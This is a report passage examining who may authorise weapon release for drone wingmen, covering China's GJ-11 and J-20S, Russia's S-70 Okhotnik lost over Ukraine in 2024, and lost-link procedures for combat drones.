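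The French and German air forces may still need a common rule on who can approve an attack, mainly because of the combat cloud. In Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026), Bellanger says that France must "absolutely continue" working on the cloud with Germany and others, and that he and his German counterpart both want common operational requirements. A network that passes targets between a Rafale and a German drone could also carry an order to attack. The two countries would then have to agree on whether a French pilot may approve a shot by a German drone, and whether the drone's software should accept that approval if German rules require another officer's.

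## What China has shown of its drone wingmen and their controllers

China has released film of a drone flying with fighters and an account of the same drone hitting a target, but it has not set out the drone's orders in as much detail as Boeing, which listed four commands for the Ghost Bat's missile shot. In the strike that state television described, two operators on the ground found the target and released the weapon. State media have also presented fighter crews as the future controllers of such drones, but none of the footage described in press accounts clearly shows a crew giving a drone an order.

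Most of the evidence concerns the GJ-11, a stealthy strike drone. The J-20S is the two-seat version of the J-20, China's best-known stealth fighter. The FH-97A is a wingman drone from a state-owned manufacturer. The table sorts the main claims into three grades. "Seen in flight" means film shows it. "Stated" means the air force, the government or the state broadcaster CCTV has claimed it. "Inferred" covers the conclusions of outside analysts. It also covers those of military commentators interviewed by Chinese media, because they do not speak for the air force.

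| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The GJ-11 flies in formation with fighters | Air force film, November 2025 | Seen in flight |
| Operators in a ground cabin control its whole flight | CCTV, November 2026 | Stated |
| An operator released the weapon in its first live-fire strike | CCTV interview, November 2026 | Stated |
| A J-20 pilot can take command of it | One radio exchange in the 2025 film | Inferred |
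| The J-20S's second crew member directs drones | CCTV programme and animation, 2022 | Stated as a purpose, not seen |
| Fighters assign it targets once they control the air | Unnamed state programme, reported by an aggregator | Stated at most, with a weak source |
| Crewed aircraft control the FH-97A | Descriptions by analysts and the press | Inferred |

### The drone beside the fighters

The GJ-11 first flew in 2013, but China did not acknowledge it until a parade in 2019. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) describes the drone's appearance in a film that the air force released for its anniversary in November 2025. The drone takes off, then flies with a J-20 and a J-16D, a two-seat aircraft that jams enemy radars. A controller, either on the ground or in a radar aircraft, tells the J-20 pilot that the drone "has arrived at position 6".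 The pilot replies that cooperation with the drone is "established".

The formation is not in doubt. Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone*, adds that the drone flew ahead of the two crewed aircraft. The word "cooperation" is harder to interpret. If the soundtrack is genuine, someone other than the pilot was following the drone until it reached its position. The pilot may then have taken command, in a handover like those in the Ghost Bat trials, or the controller may have kept command throughout, as the E-7A's crew did while a Ghost Bat flew beside a Super Hornet.

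A picture caption in The Aviationist's article goes further than the film, claiming that single-seat J-20s can control such drones. The article notes, however, that the clip shows only formation flying and that it is unclear who was controlling the GJ-11. Chen, in *China Shows Off GJ-11 Flying With Crewed Fighters, Teases New Platform*, wrote more cautiously of a "potential teaming capability".

Chinese commentators also differed over what the film proved. According to The Eurasian Times, Wang Ya'nan, editor of the Beijing magazine *Aerospace Knowledge*, thought the footage probably came from an air drill and showed a certain level of maturity. Asia Times reports that state media claimed the drone could coordinate autonomously through a digital battlefield network, while military analyst Song Zhongping cautioned that the technology was still in a training phase.

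### Two operators in a cabin

On 9 November 2026 CCTV broadcast close-up footage of the GJ-11 and introduced two of its operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, members of the first group of women the air force trained to operate drones. *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, relays the broadcaster's account. Operators sit in a command cabin and control the entire flight, sending instructions to manage the aircraft's pitch and bank. Training sessions in the cabin typically last more than six hours. If a mission requires it, a transport aircraft can carry the whole cabin to the front.

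The operators probably do not steer by hand, although this sounds like remote piloting. Tailless aircraft are difficult to keep stable, so onboard computers presumably make the constant small corrections while the operators send broader instructions. CCTV's description would fit both an instruction to climb and an instruction to patrol an area.

CCTV said that Shi and Fu hit the target with their first weapon in the drone's first live-fire strike. Shi said that cloud hid the target at first, and that she detected it and released the munition after another circuit, according to UA.News' *China says GJ-11 drone carried out first strike mission*, which summarises a TWZ report on the broadcast. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Chiny stworzyły drona stealth do niszczenia obrony przeciwlotniczej Tajwanu i Indii* credits both operators with identifying the target and using the weapon. It concludes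 that a human decided to fire in this test, which is a fair reading of Shi's account.

The software seems to have decided less here than in the Ghost Bat's missile shot, where the drone chose when to fire after receiving permission. Shi said she searched for the target, found it and released the weapon herself. By her account, the GJ-11 operated more like a remotely piloted Reaper than a loyal wingman.

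The mission was also an easy test of control, because the link to the cabin evidently kept working and the drone could circle and wait for a better view. It could hardly do that near working air defences. None of these accounts identifies who ordered the mission or gave the operators permission to fire.

TWZ questioned what CCTV meant by "first", since the GJ-11 has made test flights for years, some from forward locations. It suggested the claim might refer to a new type of weapon or a new use of the sensor. Rzeczpospolita also cites satellite images, analysed by TWZ, of three GJ-11s at Shigatse in Tibet in August and September 2025. Because these images do not come from the Chinese state, they are good evidence that the drone has deployed far from its usual test centre, but they contain no information about its controllers.

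### Whether fighters give it targets

*China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the November 2026 broadcast also promoted the GJ-11's work with J-16 and J-20 fighters. Accounts differ on whether the broadcast showed the aircraft flying together or only planning for a joint mission. UA.News describes mission planning in which the drone operates with J-16s and, in another episode, with J-20s, and Rzeczpospolita also reports that the camera showed operators planning a joint mission. But Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* reports footage of the GJ-11 flying alongside both types. The 2025 film had already shown the drone with a J-20 and a J-16D. Its flights with the ordinary J-16 are less certain, because the 2026 broadcast may have shown only a plan.

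The planning scenes are still useful evidence about control. If ground operators help plan missions with fighters, they probably also help control the drones in flight, rather than leaving them to a fighter crew for the whole sortie.

*中国「GJ-11」無人機、有人戦闘機と連携し空中戦支援へ*, a Japanese-language article from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that a state media programme on 11 November envisaged crewed fighters clearing the sky of enemy aircraft and then assigning the GJ-11 important targets. The article does not name the programme, and it says the drone would attack targets in the air, although CCTV mentioned only air-to-surface munitions when it described the weapons bay. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence for an official Chinese concept and no evidence that a fighter crew has ever directed a GJ-11 in this way.

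Even if the report is accurate, it would show only that the fighter crew chooses the target. The same article describes staff monitoring and operating the drone from a mobile command vehicle, probably the transportable cabin that CCTV described, perhaps mounted on a truck. Shi or a colleague might therefore still have to approve the attack or release the weapon. They could first check the target through the drone's own sensor, but they might know much less than the fighter crew about other aircraft nearby.

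### The second seat of the J-20S

The claim that the J-20S's second crew member directs drones goes back to an October 2022 programme on state broadcaster CCTV, which showed a twin-seat J-20 leading several drones that looked like GJ-11s. The South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets* reported that the programme confirmed the manufacturer had added the second seat for a "weapons officer". According to Wei, the drones appeared in an animation. The programme is good evidence of how state media wanted the aircraft's purpose to be understood, but an animation cannot show that the radio links or the cockpit displays exist.

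The title "weapons officer" also does not show whether directing drones would be an extra duty or the main one. The person in the back seat of a two-seat fighter commonly operates the radar and the aircraft's own missiles.

Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, gives the fullest description of how the J-20S would control drones. AI would help the rear-seat pilot process information and control several drones in real time. The drones would fly ahead into dangerous airspace, and the J-20S would direct them from far behind. Aita traces the concept to the 2024 airshow at Zhuhai, in southern China, and thinks the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 made it clearer. A J-20S led its formation over the parade, and Aita concluded that control of drones from crewed aircraft "is becoming a reality".

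The parade alone does not support that conclusion, because it did not show the J-20S working with the new drone that Aita expects it to control. The drone passed through Beijing on a truck, and the fighter flew past later. Aita also reports official statements that the J-20S connects to China's BeiDou satellites and to ground-based radars through high-bandwidth links. Those links would help a crew manage drones, but they would also make it easier for a commander on the ground to see the same information and keep the decision to fire.

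The J-20 in the 2025 film was a single-seater, which complicates the argument that controlling drones requires a second person. A lone pilot might be able to give a drone a few simple orders, with a second crew member becoming important when there are several drones or frequent decisions. It is also possible that the pilot in the film gave the drone no orders at all.

### The FH-97A and the drones on display

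The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation makes the FH-97A. According to Aita, it is a "Loyal Wingman" remotely controlled by crewed aircraft. Besides carrying missiles, it could scout, act as a decoy, designate targets, jam enemy electronics and help suppress air defences. The Eurasian Times reports a description of an upgraded version that supports reconnaissance and attack missions while controlled from the cockpit of a crewed fighter.

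Both descriptions cover how the drone is controlled but not who approves its use of weapons. A pilot might approve each shot, or might only choose the mission and leave the rest to the software. Statements by the designers would be better evidence, but neither account quotes them on this point. The Eurasian Times said only that Chinese wingman prototypes "may have undergone initial testing".

Aita reports that the FH-97A can carry small loitering munitions, which fly around an area before they strike, and launch them at ground targets. Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* quotes the commentator Zhang Xuefeng making a similar claim about the GJ-11. If such a munition finds its own target after launch, a person who approves its release has not approved the strike on a particular object. The munition could then be an autonomous weapon system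 under the ICRC's definition, even if the drone that carried it was not.

Aita had predicted that the FH-97A would appear in the September 2025 parade, but a redesigned stealth drone of similar shape appeared instead, with a single air intake on top. Janes reported that the government had said before the parade that the equipment on display came from "currently active main battle systems". Based on that statement, Aita thought the new drone was probably entering mass production.

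Song's remarks in November 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. He told Global Times that crewed and uncrewed aircraft might work together in two ways. In one, crewed aircraft control drones that attack, detect targets or guide weapons farther away. In the other, air-combat drones with highly advanced AI accompany fighters as genuine wingmen. He said the second kind were "still under development and not yet a reality". Either the government used "active" loosely in 2025, or Song defines "wingman" more strictly. CCTV calls the GJ-11 a future "loyal wingman", though the aircraft fits Song's description of the first kind, as a drone that attacks under the control of a crewed aircraft.

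A strike drone attacking a radar site can often wait while someone examines the target and authorizes a weapon release. A drone in close air combat may have only a few seconds, and a commander who insisted on approval for every shot would lose much of the drone's value. China filmed the GJ-11 against a ground target, so the footage gives little indication of how China would control a drone built to fight other aircraft.

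Displays on the ground are even less informative, because a drone's shape does not show who commands it. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 CCTV showed two stealth drones parked at Zhuhai, where an airshow was scheduled for 7 to 13 December. The commentator Fu Qianshao thought that one looked somewhat like a loyal wingman, but he could see no internal weapons bay and suggested that it might be a reconnaissance drone or even a practice target. The other had been in the 2025 parade, and CCTV suggested that it could serve as a wingman. Liang credits the drones in the parade with "autonomous collaboration" but does not explain what they would decide among themselves.

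### What pilots practise

An aviation brigade of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, has added wingman drones to the ground simulators that its younger pilots use, according to Chinese military media cited by Indian Defense News. In the simulators, the pilots face several waves of targets, changing situations and electromagnetic interference. The report did not specify the fighter, but its picture showed a J-16.

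An earlier article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, described a Central Theatre Command pilot who flew a simulated mission with computer-generated wingmen against people operating real equipment thousands of kilometres away. The English versions of both accounts are second-hand, so the exact wording of the Chinese originals is uncertain.

If the accounts are right, the air force is preparing ordinary pilots, not only test crews, to fight with drones. The simulated interference might affect the link to the drones, or only the pilot's radar or radio. The report does not state whether the virtual drones lost contact, what they did if so, or whether they fired without an order.

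*9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*, a paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reports that Chinese combat units began helping to validate tactics for teaming crewed aircraft with drones as early as 2024. One of them was probably the 9th Aviation Brigade at Wuhu in eastern China, an early operator of the J-20 fighter. The evidence is a claim by a maintainer linked to the brigade that it had supported the validation of new combat methods for the J-20. These involved "coordinated penetration operations", which presumably means drones and fighters getting through enemy air defences together.

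The institute was right to say "likely", because a maintainer is well placed to know that a trial took place and which aircraft the unit prepared, but not necessarily who commanded the drones in the air. The claim makes it more probable that the cooperation in the 2025 film reflects real work in combat units, but it does not establish whether a J-20 pilot was giving the orders.

### Who may release a weapon

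China has not published who has release authority over a drone that is working with fighters. The GJ-11's live-fire strike establishes only that an operator on the ground can release its weapon. The public record leaves several practical questions open:

- Can a fighter crew order the drone to fire, or only ask the ground operators to do it?
- Must the operators first obtain permission from a more senior officer?
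- Can anyone withdraw an approval before the weapon leaves the drone?
- Does the software have a setting that allows an attack without approval?

UA.News notes that China has not disclosed the GJ-11's level of autonomy or how it exchanges data with crewed aircraft. The answers to the first and last questions depend on both details.

The ground cabin fits Kania's judgement that the Chinese military prefers centralised control, but the footage is weak evidence for it because the broadcaster had reasons to film the operators whatever the software could do. Two young operators hitting a target with their first weapon make a good television story. A drone that selected its own target would be secret, and showing it would be awkward for a government that tells the UN that acceptable weapons remain under human control.

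The arrangement on film would also be vulnerable to jamming when the GJ-11 suppresses air defences, one of the tasks CCTV lists for it. A country under such an attack would try to jam the drone's link to the cabin, and if only the operators could release the weapon, successful jamming would stop the attack. The air force could avoid that by letting a nearby J-20 crew approve the shot over a shorter link, or by letting the drone attack targets that someone selected before take-off. With the link jammed, the second option would be hard to reconcile with the position in China's 2022 UN paper that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time for it to be acceptable.

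## Russia's Okhotnik: official claims and the aircraft lost over Ukraine

The GJ-11 evidently kept its link to its operators during the strike that Chinese state television described. Russia's nearest equivalent, the S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), crashed in eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. Most accounts hold that its operators had lost control of it and that a Russian fighter then shot it down. If so, the loss is rare evidence of how people stop a large combat drone they can no longer control. It is much weaker evidence of what the drone's software was supposed to do on its own.

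The S-70 is a flying wing about the size of a fighter. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* gives its weight as more than 20 tonnes and its reputed range as 6,000 kilometres. Its designer, Sukhoi, also makes the Su-57 stealth fighter. Sukhoi belongs to the United Aircraft Corporation (UAC), which is part of the state conglomerate Rostec.

### What "autonomous" has meant in Russian statements

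The Russian Defence Ministry did not claim any autonomy for the Okhotnik's first flight, on 3 August 2019. Its press release, quoted in the state news agency TASS's *Russian heavy strike drone Okhotnik makes first flight*, described the drone as "flown by the operator". The drone circled an airfield at 600 metres and landed after more than 20 minutes. The operator may have steered it by hand or sent broader instructions, as the GJ-11's operators probably do.

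Later that month an unnamed source told TASS about two further kinds of test. In a "partially autonomous" flight, an operator on the ground would give only a few commands. In a "completely autonomous" one, the drone would take off, perform its programme and land under its own guidance system, without an operator. UAC declined to comment.

Both terms describe flying, and the source did not mention weapons. People would still write the programme, so a drone that followed a stored route from take-off to landing would count as completely autonomous in this sense, though Joyce would probably call it automated.

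On 27 September 2019 the ministry announced the drone's first flight with an Su-57. Russian Aviation's *Russia's newest Okhotnik attack drone performs first joint flight with Su-57* (2019) quotes the ministry as saying that the S-70 flew "in the automated mode in its full configuration" and entered an "airborne alert area". That would fit either a planned route to a patrol zone or a flight with occasional commands from the ground, because the ministry did not say who was supervising.

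The ministry said the joint flight was meant to extend the fighter's radar coverage and find targets for its weapons. That requires the drone to send information to the fighter. To command the drone, the pilot would also need a link in the other direction, which the quoted statement does not mention. Air Recognition's *Okhotnik drone to engage in reconnaissance, strikes* nevertheless reported that the jet controlled the drone. *Watch Russia's S-70 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Fly With An Su-57* (2019), from The War Zone (TWZ), questioned what had actually passed between the two aircraft.

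The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) lists reports of later weapons tests, with unguided bombs in January 2021 and guided missiles in May 2022. Writing for Janes about the second test, Vranic (2022) cites a state media report in which an unnamed source said the drone had fired air-to-surface missiles developed for the Su-57 at ground targets. Vranic thought the weapon was probably the Kh-59MK2 cruise missile. The report is little evidence of how the drone was controlled, since a missile launches in much the same way whether an operator or a computer releases it.

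One official, Aleksey Krivoruchko of the Defence Ministry, did promise "autonomous attack capabilities" and said the drone would use AI, according to Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine* (2024). Those capabilities could range from flying to a target that a person had picked to picking one itself. Frontliner, a Ukrainian outlet that set out to debunk the drone's developers, paraphrases him, so the original Russian may have been more specific.

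### What the video and the wreckage show

Videos posted on 5 October 2024 show two contrails, one behind the other, near Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian-held city in the Donetsk region. A third streak leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front. The BBC describes an orange flash and places the event about 20 kilometres from the front line. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) identifies the weapon as a short-range air-to-air missile.

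The aircraft are too high for the footage to show who fired. Press reports usually name an Su-57, but Jennings notes in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for Janes, that nobody could confirm the type from the video.

The wreckage is better evidence, because Ukrainian forces recovered large, fairly intact pieces. Photographs show that the aircraft was an S-70, possibly the fourth prototype, and that it carried at least one guided glide bomb, according to The War Zone's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter*. This suggests that Russia was trying the drone out in combat. The photographs don't show whether it ever dropped a bomb.

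The bomb is limited evidence of how the drone would have attacked. Russian glide bombs of this kind use satellite navigation, so someone had probably entered, or would have entered, the coordinates of a fixed ground target. If a person chose those coordinates, the ICRC would not class the drone as an autonomous weapon system. The Kyiv-based aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told the BBC that the debris might show whether the S-70 has its own radar for finding targets or relies on coordinates loaded beforehand. No published Ukrainian analysis appears to have settled this question.

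### Who says that control failed

According to Jennings, Russian news channels quoted unnamed Defence Ministry officials as saying that the S-70 malfunctioned during a test flight and that the crewed aircraft accompanying it shot it down for safety reasons. Jennings added that the ministry itself had not commented. The BBC reported that several days later neither Moscow nor Kyiv had given an official explanation.

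Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* relays Defence Blog's account that the Su-57 and the drone took off from Akhtubinsk, about 600 kilometres from the front, to test the S-70 in live combat. In that account, a technical fault then cut the drone's contact with its ground operator, and it veered towards Ukrainian-held territory. The Kyiv Post, citing radio intercepts from a Russian flight control centre, reports that the Su-57 pilot tried and failed to regain radio control, then received an order to fire because the drone was about to enter Ukrainian-controlled airspace.

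Analysts who spoke to the BBC also thought the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because Ukrainian forces had jammed it. None of these accounts comes with a recording or document that outsiders can check, and some may share an original source.

Early reports gave other explanations. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* carried a claim by Ukrainian forces that they had shot down a Russian fighter plane near Kostiantynivka, which fits badly with the later evidence that the wreck was a drone. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 "Okhotnik" Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) reported two rival versions on the day, one crediting a missile from a Ukrainian Su-27 and the other blaming a faulty data link. Russian officials had an obvious reason to prefer a malfunction to a Ukrainian victory. The best reason to believe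 that a Russian fighter fired is that the Kyiv Post and Frontliner both came to attribute the shot to a Russian Su-57, although Ukrainian outlets had an incentive to credit Ukrainian forces.

Russia's motive for shooting down the drone is less certain than the shootdown itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* called the motive unclear and mentioned loss of control during a test over Russia as one possibility. The BBC reported an assumption that the Russians wanted to keep the drone out of enemy hands. This fits the officials' statements about safety, because a runaway drone carrying a bomb would have worried them both as a danger and as something the enemy could capture.

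### What the loss implies about the software

Many reports treat "malfunction", "lost contact" and "jamming" as the same event, but they would leave the drone in different states. A drone whose radio has failed can still follow stored instructions if its computer works, while one with a faulty computer may ignore commands it receives. The possibilities in the table are inferences, and there is not enough evidence to choose between them.

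| What may have gone wrong | What the drone would then have been doing | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link failed, and the software had no routine for that | Continuing on its last heading or programme | Fits a drone flying on towards Ukrainian territory |
| The radio link failed, and jamming also upset its navigation | Trying to follow a routine, but in the wrong place or direction | Fits equally well, since both sides jam satellite signals near the front |
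| The flight computer or another onboard system failed | Ignoring commands or its own routine | Fits the officials' word "malfunction" |
| Nothing failed, and the fighter shot it by mistake | Flying its mission normally | Fits the video, but not the accounts of lost control |

The S-70 may therefore have had a programmed response to a lost link. If the link did fail, any such response did not bring the drone home or keep it away from Ukrainian-held territory that day. A commander who could have destroyed the drone remotely would hardly have needed a fighter's missile, so the S-70 either had no self-destruct device or had one that failed, perhaps because it depended on the same radio link.

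The accounts also differ on who was controlling the drone before the failure. Defence Blog reported that its controller was on the ground. Khrapchynskyi suggested that the Su-57 was relaying a ground station's signal to the drone to extend its range. The Kyiv Post wrote that the pilot could not "regain" control, which could mean that the pilot had been commanding the drone or had only tried to restore the connection. Euromaidan Press describes control by an Su-57 pilot as something Russia intends "eventually". A ground operator with a fighter nearby is the likelier arrangement for 2024, and it would match the 2019 statements.

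### A missile as the last means of control

The shot stopped a drone that, by most accounts, nobody could command. If the Kyiv Post is right, the pilot fired on someone else's order, so the decision stayed within the chain of command. Shooting the drone down was a crude way to deactivate it, and Russia counts deactivation as a possible form of human control.

Shooting down a drone is a poor substitute for a working link because an armed aircraft has to be close by, which puts a pilot in the airspace the drone was meant to enter instead. The BBC notes that both aircraft were flying into a Ukrainian air defence zone. Shooting drones down would also get harder with several per fighter, since a fighter carries few missiles and the drones may scatter.

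If the shot was meant to protect Russia's secrets, it came too late. The Kyiv Post reported that the order to fire came before the drone reached Ukrainian-controlled airspace, but the wreck fell on Ukrainian-held ground and investigators took it away. The crash also endangered people below. ABC News described photographs of charred wreckage on a house that had caught fire.

A crewed aircraft could limit how long a drone stays out of control by shooting it down, but this could not replace human approval of an attack. Shooting down the drone would not stop a glide bomb it had already released, and a pilot watching from behind may not know that the drone has chosen the wrong target.

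One incident isn't enough to establish a policy. The Su-57 may have been there to exchange sensor data, relay commands or watch over a test, as a Super Hornet did when the Ghost Bat released its bomb in California. No public Russian document appears to assign escorting pilots to destroy drones that stop responding. According to RBC-Ukraine, pro-Russian channels presented the loss as good news because it was only a drone. That is propaganda, but a commander could order a pilot to shoot down a drone more readily than a crewed aircraft.

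### The two-seat Su-57 and Russian plans since the loss

Russia has increasingly looked to a second crew member in the fighter to control the drones, an idea that predates the crash. The Aviationist mentions a 2021 plan to attach S-70s to Su-57 squadrons, and VPK.name's *Второе кресло в кабине создает новую роль для Су-57* refers to reports from the same year of a two-seat Su-57 whose navigator-operator would control the Okhotnik. A 2023 UAC patent described the rear cockpit as an "air command post" from which an operator could direct a group of aircraft.

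The two-seat Su-57D first flew on 19 May 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *Russia reveals twin-seat Su-57D combat aircraft*). Rostec said it could be used for "organizing and managing combat operations of a joint group of manned and unmanned aircraft" (United Aircraft Corporation, *Two-seat prototype of the Su-57 fifth-generation fighter performed its maiden flight*). On 31 August, Rostec repeated that the Su-57D would be able to control groups of combat drones (Lenta.ru, 2026, *«Ростех» назвал ключевые задачи двухместного Су-57*).

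In August, Mikhail Strelets, the director of Sukhoi's design bureau, explained why the Su-57 has a two-seat version. In *Двухместный Су-57 дает подойти к реализации технологии шестого поколения* (2026), from the armed forces' television channel Zvezda, he says that an operator in the second cockpit could manage drones such as the Okhotnik, as well as swarms, while the other pilot concentrates on the main combat task. He added that the aircraft would be used to test "combat artificial intelligence", which his bureau was developing. He did not say whether that software would advise the crew, fly the drones or help to choose targets.

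In November, the state channel Channel One showed the Su-57D's cockpit, which has a screen almost as wide as the instrument panel. Indian Defense News' *Russia Reveals Su-57D Panoramic Cockpit Designed For Okhotnik Drone Command* (2026) describes the planned division of work, in which the pilot in front flies and fights while the operator behind manages sensors, electronic warfare, outside data and drones. This is a sensible way to relieve an overloaded pilot, but it gives the operator three jobs besides supervising drones. According to the report, the footage shows little about how well the arrangement would work in combat.

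Controlling drones from the Su-57D is still only a plan. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news site Glavcom pointed out that Russia had published no test results to confirm that the aircraft can do it. There appears to be no confirmed report of an S-70 combat sortie since October 2024 or of a new prototype, although, according to Frontliner, Rostec's head declared in early 2023 that series production was under way. In June 2026 UAC's chief executive, Vadim Badekha, told TASS that some of the company's heavy combat drone projects were in use or in the final stage of testing, but he did not name the S-70 in the remarks reported by VPK.name.

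The Okhotnik may not be the only drone that Su-57 crews are meant to direct. In September Rostec announced a family of stealth drones for the Su-57E, the fighter's export version, and sent them to an airshow in Egypt, according to Gazeta.ru's *«Ростех» разработал семейство стелс-беспилотников для Су-57Э* (2026). Rostec said drones were changing from auxiliary scouts into full strike aircraft. None of these announcements specifies whether the fighter's crew would approve each strike, or what a drone should do if the crew lost contact with it.

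## What the drone does when communication fails

Large drones normally carry instructions for a lost link. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, the aircraft usually follows pre-programmed procedures until the link returns or the flight ends safely. Manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what a drone that has lost its link will do. The procedures mainly determine where an unarmed drone flies, but they also determine whether a loyal wingman may fire a weapon while nobody can stop it.

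### How links work and how they break

A direct radio link needs a clear line between two antennas, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. The limit in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. Two aircraft at 12,000 metres could in theory stay in contact up to 900 kilometres apart. A ground station with a ten-metre mast would lose contact with a drone flying at 300 metres after about 85 kilometres, and a ridge could block the signal much sooner. A drone that descends to hide from enemy radar may therefore lose contact with its controller.

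Military networks can carry orders over such links. TWZ's *Third Marine XQ-58 Valkyrie Flight Test Uses Link 16 For Control* describes the US Marine Corps using Link 16, a common American tactical network, with a Valkyrie. Links beyond the line of sight, often through a satellite, are not limited by the horizon. According to Seapower (2026), Kratos used such a link to command a Marine Corps Valkyrie in California in April 2026 and passed control in flight from its own ground station to another control interface.

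A jammer transmits on the link's frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a defender's jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the controller is. If a jammer is 50 kilometres from the drone and the controller's equally powerful transmitter is 200 kilometres away, the jammer's signal arrives 16 times stronger. Designers respond with directional antennas and links that hop between frequencies.

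A drone's uplink and downlink can fail separately. If the uplink fails, the controller may still see what the drone is doing but cannot change it. If only the downlink fails, the controller can send an order but cannot see the result. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes an MQ-9 Reaper whose uplink failed three seconds after touchdown. The crew could apparently still see the drone's camera picture. The pilot had just set the engine to ground idle, but the drone's lost-link software took over the engine setting. The Air Force lost the aircraft, which was worth US$21.5 million.

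A stealthy aircraft may also stop transmitting deliberately, because an enemy can detect its radio signals. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* (Lv, Ran, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Beihang University and other Chinese institutions, says that crewed aircraft have to stay silent on such missions to avoid early detection. It also argues that control of drones must move from the ground to aircraft near the fighting. These aims conflict, because the pilot closest to the drone may have the strongest reason not to transmit.

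A drone can receive signals without transmitting, so a command aircraft farther back could still send it orders, although the sender would not know whether they had arrived. The drone's software must also be given the length of any planned silence. Otherwise it might treat the silence as a failure and turn for home mid-mission.

### What can change in a minute

At the altitudes where jets cruise, an aircraft at Mach 0.9 covers about 265 metres a second, so two flying straight at each other have a closing speed of about 530 metres a second. If a drone loses its link for 60 seconds while it and an enemy fighter approach each other at that speed, the distance between them shrinks by about 32 kilometres, for example from 80 to 48.

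The fighter may also have turned, so after a minute it could be anywhere within 16 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 800 square kilometres. The area is π(vt)², where v is the target's speed and t the length of the outage, so an outage five times as long makes the area 25 times larger.

| Length of outage | Closing distance, head-on | How far the target could have moved | Area in which it could be |
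|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 km | 2.7 km | 22 km² |
| 60 seconds | 32 km | 16 km | 800 km² |
| 5 minutes | 160 km | 80 km | 20,000 km² |

Other aircraft also move during the outage. An airliner 30 kilometres from the fighter when the link failed could be beside it a minute later. A drone with a good radar might track all these movements, but the controller could not.

### Seven rules for a lost link

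Designers and commanders can choose from or combine roughly seven responses to lost communication. For example, a drone might continue its patrol for two minutes and then return to base. The table lists the decision behind each response and what could go wrong before the drone carries it out.

| Rule | What a person decided, and when | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Return or hold | Planners chose a route home or a waiting area before take-off | Enemy defences may now cover the route |
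| Rejoin the formation | Planners chose a meeting point, or told the drone to follow certain aircraft | The fighters may have left, or may be hiding |
| Continue unarmed tasks | The controller assigned the task, usually in flight | The task may no longer matter, or the drone's radar may reveal the team |
| Finish an approved attack | The controller approved an attack on one aircraft, seconds or minutes before the loss | The target may turn away, or an airliner may come close |
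| Attack within preset limits | A commander chose an area, a period and types of target, perhaps hours before | Friendly or civilian aircraft may enter the area |
| Defend itself | Engineers and commanders defined a threat, perhaps months before | A friendly aircraft may match the definition |
| Destroy itself | Engineers and commanders set the conditions before take-off | The drone may be over a town, or the link may be about to return |

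Many remotely controlled aircraft already have software that returns them to base automatically, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*. Defence Industry Europe's *Kratos* reports that on one test flight, a Valkyrie flew to its landing site during a simulated loss of communications and landed within the target zone. Airbus is adapting the Valkyrie for Europe, but Airbus's own mission software could handle a lost link differently. Automatic return can also fail. In *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*, Mark describes a US Army Shadow drone that should have returned automatically after its link broke but did not. In combat, if drones predictably returned after losing contact, the enemy would also know when its jamming had worked.

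To rejoin a formation, the drone must find the other aircraft and avoid hitting them, using its own sensors or a stored plan. Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* reports that a Valkyrie lost connectivity after take-off but still flew semi-autonomously with an F-22 and an F-35. The drone was carrying equipment to pass data between the two fighters, so it may have lost that connection rather than the link that carried its orders.

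A drone that loses contact with its operators can remain useful by continuing unarmed tasks without being allowed to fire. In 2018, an American research programme called Distributed Battle Management aimed to make this possible. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that its software would keep a drone on target while its operators were temporarily out of touch. The software could work out when and how to shoot, but a person would have to review the attack first. Kallberg, quoted in the article, said that the drone "is not going to have the authority to release a weapon" without someone checking. This statement is unusually clear about release authority during an outage, but it describes a research project that was due to end in 2019.

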